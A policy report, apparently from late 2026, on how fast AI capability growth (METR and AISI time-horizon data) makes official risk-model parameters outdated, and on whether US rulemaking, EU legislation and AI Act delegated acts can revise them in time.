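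The slope of 1 is an assumption, and METR's data suggest it is too steep. In March, METR (2026) described the logistic curve it fits to each AI model's results. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which implies a slope of only about 0.4 per doubling. The slope is this low partly because the model occasionally fails very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, which implies a slope of about 0.65.

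The slope for a particular step in an attack could be steeper than METR's, because METR's curve averages over tasks that an AI model can do easily and tasks that it can't do at all, and averaging flattens the curve. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An AI model's chance of completing a particular step might therefore go from near zero to near one within a generation or two. An authority could start from 0.4 but should also test a steeper value.

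The calculation also treats the three steps as independent. If an AI model that can do one step can do all of them, the steps succeed or fail together, and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.119 rather than 0.119³. Over 12 months at a four-month doubling time, that probability rises to 0.731, so the estimated harm grows about sixfold instead of 230-fold. But the estimate also starts at $238 million rather than $3.4 million, so an authority that assumed independence would underestimate the harm by a factor of 70 from the start.

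The next table gives the growth in expected harm over 12 months, with a starting success chance of 0.119 per step in every case.

| Doubling time | Independent steps, slope 1 | Independent steps, slope 0.4 | Steps together, slope 1 | Steps together, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 420-fold | 41-fold | 7.5-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 4 months | about 230-fold | 18-fold | 6.1-fold | 2.6-fold |
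| 7 months | 47-fold | 5.6-fold | 3.6-fold | 1.8-fold |

The assumptions about slope and independence matter more than the doubling time. The answer changes by a factor of between 2 and 9 from the top row to the bottom, and by a factor of between 26 and more than 120 from the first column to the last. Public argument about AI progress is mostly about the doubling time, but an authority would learn more about how quickly its estimate becomes outdated by finding out whether the same AI models succeed at all the steps of an attack.

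The same calculation can also give the maximum age of the data for a tolerable error. Suppose the authority wants the official estimate to be too low by no more than a factor of two, and capability doubles every four months. With independent steps and a slope of 1, the data can be at most about one month old. With a slope of 0.4, the limit is 2.7 months, or a little over eight months if the steps also succeed or fail together. If capability doubles every seven months instead, the limit ranges from two to 15 months. Yearly revision would be enough only in the 15-month case, and only with a lag of less than three months.

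### Uncertainty about the doubling time

AISI's estimates for cyber tasks show how quickly the doubling time itself can go out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months, and it published the same figure for some areas of performance in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By February 2026, its internal estimate for cyber tasks had fallen to 4.7 months. AISI published that estimate in May, but by then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both done substantially better than the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

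An authority that had relied on the November figure and accepted one missed doubling would have let its data get eight months old, which is 1.7 doublings at the February rate. In the invented example with a slope of 1, it would have expected the harm to reach at most $39 million before the next revision, but the true figure would have been about $155 million.

Leaving out any single AI model kept the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate was weaker at the top of the scale, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. Without the limit, AI models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A later version of Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete both of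 AISI's simulated network attacks, including the industrial one that the version AISI first tested had failed to complete. Testing only when a developer releases a new product would have missed that improvement.

Other teams get different numbers for similar abilities. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research applied METR's method to offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus used a 50% success rate and AISI used 80%, on different tasks, which may explain the whole gap between Lyptus's 5.7 months and AISI's 4.7.

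Changing the tasks alone shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different quantity. The estimate for the period since 2023 is 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161. METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure, which covers a shorter period. It had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

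In January, one of the original study's main authors complained in METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. He also noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which works out to a doubling every three and a half months.

If a measured horizon is twice the true one, the authority's estimate of that AI model's capabilities is one doubling too high, equivalent to four months of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR reports that the choice of tasks often leaves horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and in March it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. An authority that revised its numbers every month based on one new AI model would often be reacting to noise.

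Errors that affect all AI models equally distort the measured trend less than the measured level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis is a blog post with AI-written code, and it did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time. Still, it suggests that an authority can trust the measured rate of progress more than the measured level. The authority needs only the rate to apply T + L ≤ kD, but it needs the level to estimate the chance that a step succeeds.

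The rate may have increased since these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main finding that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined capability index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If growth in time horizons sped up in proportion, a four-month doubling time would fall to about two months, and so would the maximum age of the data for k = 1. That conversion is a guess, because the index does not measure time horizons and the investigation covered only one company.

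The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR judged progress to have roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes AI models that Anthropic had not released, so an authority that tests only released products would see a speed-up later than the developer does.

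### Does harm rise as fast as the scores?

So far, the calculation has assumed that an attacker's chance of success rises as fast as the test results do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest measurements, which depend heavily on the kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but were weaker on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, but this is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

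Laboratory work is an example of the second kind. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without help from AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those without. A mapping from biology benchmarks to laboratory success would have matched this result only if it had predicted no benefit from AI. But only about four people in one group and five in the other completed the work, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It is good evidence against a very large effect from the AI models of mid-2025, but weak evidence about a moderate one.

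Direct evidence like this trial also takes months to collect and publish. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and was published about six months after it ended, which is one and a half doublings at the four-month rate. An authority that adopted the result on the day it appeared would already have exceeded the limit for k = 1. Benchmarks take only weeks but measure harm indirectly. A trial of this kind gets much closer to the real activity, but developers have since replaced the AI models it describes.

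Evidence from ordinary business is consistent with the trial. In early 2025, Caputo observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI models had spread slowly through the economy and had disappointed in many practical uses, though they sometimes exceeded expectations. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argues that AI models complete much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies, and that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published figures of the same quality. METR accepts part of the criticism, since its own studies found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result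 instead of running automatic checks.

These findings transfer only partly to crime. A company needs reliable, maintainable work, whereas an attacker can tolerate untidy code and may need only one success in many attempts. A computer can also check many of the steps in an attack, since an exploit either opens the system or doesn't. This makes cyberattacks more like the tasks on which AI models have improved fastest. AISI's simulated attacks support that view, because they require sustained planning across a whole network. However, those networks were small and undefended, and the AI model started with access to them. AISI says its evidence does not show how these abilities would work against defended systems.

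Slower transfer would lengthen the effective doubling time. If only half of each doubling in the test horizon carried over to real attacks, a four-month doubling time would effectively become eight months. After a year, the expected harm in the invented example would be about $108 million with a slope of 1, or 32 times the official figure. With a slope of 0.4, it would be $15.5 million, or nearly five times as high as the official figure. Slow adoption would therefore weaken the argument for very frequent revision, but a figure that nobody had updated for a year would still be much too low, at least if the steps are independent.

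In principle, an authority could check its model by comparing predictions with recorded harm. Murray and colleagues propose reviewing a risk model if it predicts ten times the damage and the yearly statistics show no effect. A 230-fold rise would be hard to overlook, so if losses a year later were nowhere near it, the authority should suspect its slope or its assumption of independence before the doubling time. But data on harm traceable to AI are scarce, and there are none for catastrophes that have never happened. A yearly comparison also comes only once every three doublings at the four-month rate.

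Until better data exist, the authority can at least avoid assuming that every parameter goes out of date at the same speed. Suppose a computer can check two of the three steps in the example, while the third depends on judgement or physical work at which AI gives no extra help. With a slope of 1 and a four-month doubling time, the first two success chances rise to 0.731 within a year and the third stays at 0.119. The expected harm is then about $127 million, which is 38 times the starting figure, compared with 230 times if all three chances had risen to 0.731. As long as the third chance stays at 0.119, the expected harm cannot exceed $238 million. The authority needs new data on the two fast steps every few months. It can update the slow step less often, but has to keep testing whether it is still slow, because the expected harm would rise about sixfold if that step caught up with the other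 two.

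## How long does full rulemaking take?

Collecting new data every few months helps only if the authority can turn them into binding numbers about as fast, and full rulemaking is slower than that. A major US rule usually takes one to four years, depending on which rules are sampled and what is counted as the start of the process. The European Union needed about eight months for an urgent amendment to its AI Act. Legal scholars call this gap between technology and the law that governs it the pacing problem.

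### The steps in the United States

Suppose a US agency owned the risk model in the invented example and wanted to raise the success chance from 0.119. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the steps in its report *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). Staff first gather evidence, set out the options and get their managers' approval to begin. They then draft the proposed rule, a preamble that gives the reasons for it, and any analyses that other laws require, such as one of the effect on small businesses.

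If the rule is significant, the draft goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that generally has 90 days to review it. A rule counts as significant if, for example, it could affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or raises novel policy issues, so a rule setting numbers that affect the release of AI models would very likely qualify. The review often changes the rule. Of the 12 rules that GAO followed through OIRA, 10 changed, five of them in the regulatory text. For example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted companies to keep samples of dietary supplements for three years, and the review cut this to two. An official risk model might also need scientific peer review, which White House guidance from 2004 calls for when agencies rely on influential analytic models.

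The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may send in data and arguments. The agency must respond to them, either by changing the rule or by explaining in the final version why it did not. A significant rule then goes back to OIRA for a second review, and the two reviews together can take six months. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis of how US law could define the most advanced AI models, the agency must normally wait 30 to 60 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. Opponents can also sue, but the durations below exclude time in court.

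### Measured durations

GAO timed 16 important rules that four agencies completed between January 2006 and May 2008. They took just over four years on average from the first internal work to publication. The shortest, from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), took about eight months, and the longest, from the FDA, took nearly 14 years. The SEC, which was exempt from OIRA review at the time, averaged just over a year for its four rules. Rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) averaged five and a half years. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all agencies. The median time from proposal to final rule was about one year, and most rules had taken at least as long to reach the proposal stage.

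A much larger study, *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012), measures the time from proposal to final rule for rules that the Interior Department proposed between 1950 and 1990. It tests the claim that courts, Congress and the White House had added so many requirements since the mid-1970s that agencies could no longer make necessary rules in a reasonable time. Until 1975, the department finalised about 80% of the proposals that became final rules within 200 days. From 1976, it finalised 40% in that time, 65% within a year and 90% within about two years. Yackee and Yackee accept that rulemaking slowed but consider the evidence for a serious problem weak, since most rules still took less than two years.

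Yackee and Yackee found that the Fish and Wildlife Service finished almost all of its ordinary rules within a year, but fewer than 60% of those on endangered species. They suggest that complex evidence or political controversy may explain the difference. An AI risk model would involve both, so rulemaking for one may also take longer.

Two groups with opposite views on regulation have measured how long the most expensive rules take. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that thinks agencies face too few barriers, examined 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014 in *What Regulatory Ossification*. The median time from a rule's first appearance on the government's public agenda to its publication was 401 days. Nearly half of the rules took less than a year, but 11% took more than five. Public Citizen, which campaigns for stronger protections, gives an average of 2.4 years over two decades in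 *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, rising to 3.4 years for rules completed in 2015. Its figures are higher partly because a few very long cases raise an average but barely affect a median. The Regulatory Review reports medians of 2.1 years for rules whose comment period the agency extended and just under one year for the others. Revisions that companies contest would probably fall in the slower group.

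The procedure accounts for only part of the delay. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes another analysis by Yackee and Yackee, which found that rules subject to additional requirements did not take longer after accounting for other differences between the rules. Perhaps agencies work hardest on the rules that attract the most scrutiny. The Cato Institute notes that the Obama administration completed 61 major rules under its new financial and health insurance laws in about two years. An agency that gave its risk model the same priority could probably finish faster than the median, but it would have to do so at every revision.

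### The AI Omnibus

An EU law normally needs a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The AI Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), recently went through this process quickly. It amended the AI Act, mainly to postpone obligations for high-risk AI systems.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
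| Commission proposal | 19 November 2025 |
| Opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee | 18 March 2026 |
| Opinion of the Committee of the Regions | 7 May 2026 |
| Parliament's vote | 16 June 2026 |
| Council's decision | 29 June 2026 |
| Signature | 8 July 2026 |
| Publication | 24 July 2026 |
| Entry into force | 27 July 2026 |

The Omnibus took 250 days in all, including 41 after Parliament voted on the text. The AI Act itself took more than three years, from April 2021 to August 2024. The Omnibus moved faster partly because it had a hard deadline. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026, six days after the amendment took effect. If the Omnibus had missed that date, companies would have been bound by rules before the technical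 standards for them were ready. An outdated number in a risk model creates no comparable deadline, because nothing visible happens on the day it becomes wrong.

Reopening a law also opens the rest of it to negotiation. Besides changing the dates, the Omnibus adds prohibitions on AI systems for intimate imagery and for child sexual abuse material, and gives the EU's AI Office more powers. These may be good changes, but an authority that needs legislation to correct one parameter risks having to renegotiate its scenarios or its tolerance threshold too.

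### A number in the statute

California, New York and Illinois have laws on advanced AI that define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An agency cannot change a statutory threshold like this without authority from the legislature. California's law requires an annual reassessment of its definitions, but the reassessment does not itself amend the statute.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argues that the training-compute threshold never had a strong technical basis. It comes from a US executive order of October 2023, when no AI model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 became the first to pass it, in February 2025, and she cites Epoch AI, which projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold is also becoming too high for some models, because developers can now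 reach a given capability with less training, copy much of that capability into a smaller model, or use the computation for answering instead. It can therefore cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

New York shows that a legislature can sometimes act quickly. Its law originally covered only AI models that had cost at least $100 million in computation and smaller models derived from them, but amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. The change made the law easier for companies to follow but did not make the threshold more current. Three states now share the threshold, which gives each a reason not to change it alone.

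A threshold fixed by statute can undermine an agency's power to update another. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have let an agency change the training compute threshold starting in 2027. But the bill would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and only a new statute could have changed that figure. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that computation gets cheaper over time. Very large models could eventually have cost less than $100 million and escaped the law, whatever compute threshold the agency chose.

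### How far an agency can redefine its terms

For decades, US courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, a practice known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended it in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now follow an agency's interpretation only if it persuades them.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the difference with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but had not clearly said how powerful a small motor could be. In 2010, the department included motors of up to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small, and in 2011 a court upheld the department's definition because it was reasonable. Today, a court would probably compare the two definitions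 and choose the one it thought closer to the statute. The department could still win but would be less sure of it, and an agency that expects a lawsuit may revise its definitions less often.

The major questions doctrine is a second obstacle. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, agencies have needed clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great "economic or political significance". The same analysis describes a hypothetical law that lets the Commerce Department update the technical conditions for a frontier model. The department uses a limit on training computation for ten years, until a new kind of AI reaches dangerous abilities with very little training. If the department then adds a capability test, a court might rule that Congress had never clearly authorised the change.

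An agency is therefore fairly safe raising a number that the statute tells it to update, but replacing the measure itself is riskier. This is a problem for an official risk model because raising a number doesn't help once a benchmark has reached its ceiling or if the model's structure leaves out a kind of attack. Congress could avoid much of this problem by explicitly authorising the agency to change the indicators, test protocol, mapping and structure as well as the parameters.

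That authorisation cannot be unlimited, because Congress has to give an agency some guiding principle when it delegates power to make rules. Courts have applied this requirement so loosely that the Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. But some commentators expect the Court to tighten it. If it does, a law that let an agency revise anything in its risk model for any reason could be struck down.

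### Computer export limits in the 1990s

The United States has already tried to regulate a fast-moving technology with a fixed number. In the 1990s, it restricted exports of powerful computers that other countries might use to design weapons, measuring their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) records that in January 1996 the US government raised the limits above which exporters of powerful computers needed a licence and sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 included countries that might pose a security risk, and tier 4 countries could buy almost nothing. A second GAO report from the same day found that the decision relied on a Stanford University study with serious weaknesses. The study had too little evidence for its claim that such computers had become impossible to control, and it did not examine what countries of concern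 could do with them.

Congress responded in November 1997 with a law that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Four government departments then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a licence. To change the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, the President had to send Congress a report justifying the new level and then wait 180 days.

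President Clinton sent such a report in July 1999, though GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that it did not fully meet the legal requirements. The limit rose to 6,500 MTOPS in January 2000, and the government scheduled a further rise to 12,500 for August. The six-month wait took up most of the seven months between the two increases. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. The amended law, in *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56*, excludes days when either house has adjourned without setting a date to return.

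A shorter wait could not fix the measure, MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) included an appendix on clustering, which means linking separate computers so that they work together. A limit on each machine misses what a cluster can do, much as a benchmark for a single AI agent misses what a group of agents can do. MTOPS eventually became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the controls in the years that followed as "ineffective at best". In the mid-2000s, the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* still mentioned repeal of the 1997 provisions as something Congress might consider.

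Outdated export limits were too strict, so computer companies lost sales and pressed for each revision. But an outdated parameter in an AI risk model will more often make the official risk estimate too low. Developers benefit from a low estimate, at least in the short term, and the people at risk may not know that it is outdated.

### The case for slowness

The delays in rulemaking provide some protection. Companies get time to prepare, the agency has to give reasons, and outsiders can check the evidence before the rule binds anyone. These protections matter for a risk model because its inputs can contain mistakes, such as the grading errors Anthropic found in its Cybench results. The Stanford study shows that an agency can have weak grounds for a technical change when it faces commercial pressure to act. The Cato Institute adds that analysis gets worse when agencies rush, and that courts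 may later reject the result.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that lawmakers should mostly leave new technology to old, general law, such as the rules on fraud and compensation for harm. In his view, regulators cannot gather enough changing, local information to write good detailed rules, and the largest companies are best placed to shape the rules they do write. He also argues that detailed rules go out of date because agencies find them too hard to amend. This last objection applies especially to an official risk model, which may contain dozens of numbers that all need maintenance.

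General law has lasted because judges can apply a broad standard, such as reasonable care, to cases that nobody foresaw. But judges refine such standards through disputes over past harm. There may be no earlier cases to learn from before a catastrophe, and the company responsible might be unable to pay for the damage. Liability could still discourage carelessness, but regulators can't use it to determine how dangerous an AI model is before release.

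A slow process doesn't reliably prevent capture either, where an industry controls its own regulator. A large developer has the staff to answer every consultation, while a small research group may not. Dickinson himself describes legislation and rulemaking as both slow and prone to capture. He also warns that agencies avoid burdensome procedures by issuing informal guidance, which is harder for the public to challenge. Publishing the evidence and reasons for a rule protects against capture more than a long process does, and an agency could publish them for a quick revision too.

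A statute can also combine a broad standard with exact numbers. A draft of SB 1047 from May 2024 covered any AI model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That standard would have kept up with more efficient training without an amendment, but someone would have had to judge which new AI models met it, and companies could not have been sure in advance whether theirs did. An official risk model is partly meant to replace such case-by-case judgements, so it cannot consist only of broad standards. Legislators could instead put the standard in the statute, such as a tolerable level of harm and a duty to use current evidence, and keep the numbers elsewhere.

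### Rulemaking against the age limit

The next table uses each of these durations as the processing lag L in the rule T + L ≤ kD from the previous section. It shows how many times capability would double before the new number became law.

| Procedure | Source | Duration | Doublings, D = 7 months | Doublings, D = 4 months | Doublings, D = 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Omnibus, from proposal to entry into force | European Union | 8 months | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
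| Median major US rule, from first listing to publication | Cato Institute | 13 months | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 90% of Interior Department rules after 1975, from proposal to publication | Yackee and Yackee | 24 months | 3.4 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Average of 16 US rules, from first work to publication | GAO | 4 years | 6.9 | 12 | 16 |

The table understates the delay, because it treats the measurements as taken on the day the clock starts and leaves out the 30 to 60 days before a US rule takes effect. Even so, every procedure takes longer than one doubling at every doubling rate, so an authority that can accept only one missed doubling cannot use any of them, however often it revises. If it can accept two and capability doubles every seven months, it has 14 months. The median US rule takes more than 13 of those, and the wait before it takes effect uses up the rest.

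In the invented example, an official estimate that took 13 months to become law would be badly out of date by the day it took effect. With a four-month doubling time and independent steps, the true annual harm would have risen from $3.4 million to about $960 million if the slope is 1, or about $75 million if it is 0.4. Even if the steps succeed or fail together and the slope is 0.4, the estimate would be too low by a factor of nearly three.

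Starting the next rulemaking before the last one ends would help a little. An agency that works on one revision at a time needs 13 months for each, so its data would be 26 months old just before each replacement. An agency that overlapped its revisions could publish a new figure every few months, but each figure would still rest on data that was 13 months old at publication. The agency could also update the figure shortly before publishing the final rule. But if the change were large, it might have to publish a supplemental proposal and ask for comments again.

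Full rulemaking is better suited to setting the tolerance threshold, a political choice that can stand for decades. It is also a reasonable way to decide which parts of the risk model the authority may change later and what evidence it must publish when it does. A year or more of argument is justified for these decisions, but it is too long for setting a success probability that AI progress can double in four months.

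## How much faster are delegated acts and technical annexes?

Legislators can avoid much of this delay by fixing the structure of a risk model in the law and letting an agency change the numbers. In the European Union, the usual tool is a delegated act, which the European Commission uses to change parts of a law under powers granted by that law. The numbers are often in a technical annex, which the Commission can amend without changing the main articles. In principle, a delegated act can take about half a year. The only real test for AI so far is a threshold for the most advanced models. A journalist reported in July 2025 that the Commission was planning to update the threshold, but it had not changed by September 2026.

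### What the Commission may change

The EU AI Act puts extra obligations on developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning models advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Developers must test these models for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model by decision if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

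This scheme classifies AI models rather than modelling risk, but it divides the work between the legislature and the European Commission as an official risk model might. The legislature decided that the most capable AI models should carry extra duties, and Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission has said it could change the threshold's value or add further thresholds.

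That power also covers benchmarks. Because Article 51(3) mentions them explicitly, the Commission could add a benchmark to the computation threshold with less legal doubt than a US agency would face under an unclear statute. It is less clear that the Commission could drop the threshold altogether, since the article's word "supplement" suggests adding a measure rather than replacing one.

Annex XIII lists the criteria for designating an AI model, including its size, training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output it handles, its results in evaluations, and its numbers of business and individual users. The EU AI Act's Recital 111, an explanatory passage at the front of the law, calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria. The annex has no formula for combining them, so two officials could study the same AI model and reach different conclusions. The Commission may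 also update the criteria by delegated act. An annex for an official risk model would have to contain the mapping from test results to a risk estimate, so that anyone with the results could reproduce the estimate.

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets legislators delegate to the Commission only non-essential elements of a law, and the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. The Court of Justice explained what counts as essential in 2012, when it annulled rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders that the Council had adopted through a shortened procedure. The rules covered matters such as stopping and searching ships, and the Court found that writing them meant making political choices between conflicting interests, including the rights of the people on board. By the same reasoning, the Commission could probably update a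 success probability in a risk model, but not decide how many expected deaths society should accept.

### The minimum time for a delegated act

Article 97 of the AI Act sets out the procedure for delegated acts. In the 2024 text, the Commission has the power to adopt them for five years from 1 August 2024, and this power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Before adopting an act, the Commission consults experts from the member states and normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment. After adoption, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. They can block the act but not rewrite it, so they don't negotiate over the wording. The act can take effect sooner if both say early that they won't object.

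If measurements and expert estimates take six weeks, as calculated earlier, public comment takes one month, and the objection period takes three months, the processing lag is 5.5 months, or 8.5 if Parliament or the Council asks for more time. These totals leave out drafting, translation and the consultation of national experts, so most delegated acts would take longer.

In the 5.5 months a delegated act takes, AI capabilities would double 0.8 times at the seven-month rate, 1.4 times at the four-month rate and 1.9 times at the 89-day rate. An authority that accepts only one missed doubling could therefore rely on delegated acts only if capabilities double every seven months, and it would need a new act every six weeks. If it accepts two missed doublings and capabilities double every four months, it would need a new act every two and a half months.

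The invented example assumes independent steps and a four-month doubling time. By the day the new estimate took effect, the true annual harm would have risen from $3.4 million to about $85 million if the slope is 1, or to about $14 million if it is 0.4. Delegated acts are fast enough for changes to the model's structure and for parameters that change slowly, such as the harm from a successful attack, but too slow for success chances that follow AI progress.

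### The 10²⁵ threshold

The Commission began technical work early. The European Commission (2025) reports that its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to study how to classify general-purpose AI models. One of the six resulting reports covered training compute thresholds.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 30 July 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans on 18 September. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

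In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of AI models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

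The Commission could enforce the obligations from 2 August 2026, when the threshold was still 10²⁵. A month later, Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel criticised the threshold as outdated in a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*. He expected hundreds of AI models to exceed it within a few years and said that what worked six months ago may no longer apply. The Commission does not appear to have published a delegated act changing the threshold by December 2026.

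More than 13 months after the report of a planned update, the number was the same, even though it could be changed through the faster procedure. In the meantime, the EU had taken the whole AI Omnibus through the slower procedure, from proposal to entry into force, in 250 days. The objection period can't explain the delay in updating the number, because it starts only once the Commission has adopted an act.

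Deadlines probably explain much of the difference. The Omnibus had one, whereas Article 51(3) requires action only "when necessary". LexisNexis notes that the Commission can choose its own timing when a law sets no date. The amended EU AI Act is stricter elsewhere. It gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts on high-risk AI systems that product-safety laws already cover, and requires it to check every year whether its list of high-risk uses needs changes.

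Deadlines help, but regulators can still miss them. The EU's 2012 law on biocides, which include disinfectants and insect repellents, required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled two years later that the Commission had failed in its duty. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017. Without a fixed date, a case over "when necessary" would be much harder to win, because the Commission could reply that the change was not necessary yet.

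The Commission also had reasons to wait. Companies need to know which rules will apply to them, and the Commission could not enforce the obligations until August 2026. A threshold that is too low mainly creates extra work and expense for developers, and doesn't leave dangerous AI models outside the law. One case is also weak evidence of how the Commission would maintain its own risk model. But two large governments were pressing for this change, which would help companies. An update that raised the official risk estimate and put more duties on developers would have fewer powerful supporters, so it could take longer still.

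Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on which models the law should cover. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes systemic-risk models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. If the law should cover only the leading models, the threshold has to rise as developers spend more on training. It has to fall if the law should cover every model above a fixed level of danger, because developers learn to reach the same ability with less computation.

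Suppose the computation used in the largest training runs quadruples every year, while the computation needed for a given ability halves. After three years, a threshold meant to cover only the leading models would need to rise from 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁶. One meant to cover the same abilities as before would need to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁴, more than 500 times lower. The Act's definition favours covering only the leading models, but Article 51(3) lists "algorithmic improvements" as a reason for updates, which points towards a lower threshold. The Commission would have to choose between these aims before technical work could determine the threshold.

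### Decisions about single AI models

The Commission can correct individual cases without changing the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of an AI model passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The General FAQ explains that the developer can then argue that the AI model is not among the most capable. If the Commission agrees, the extra obligations end when it informs the developer. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the AI model met the threshold. The Act therefore already has a basic form of the rebuttal that Bengio and others supported.

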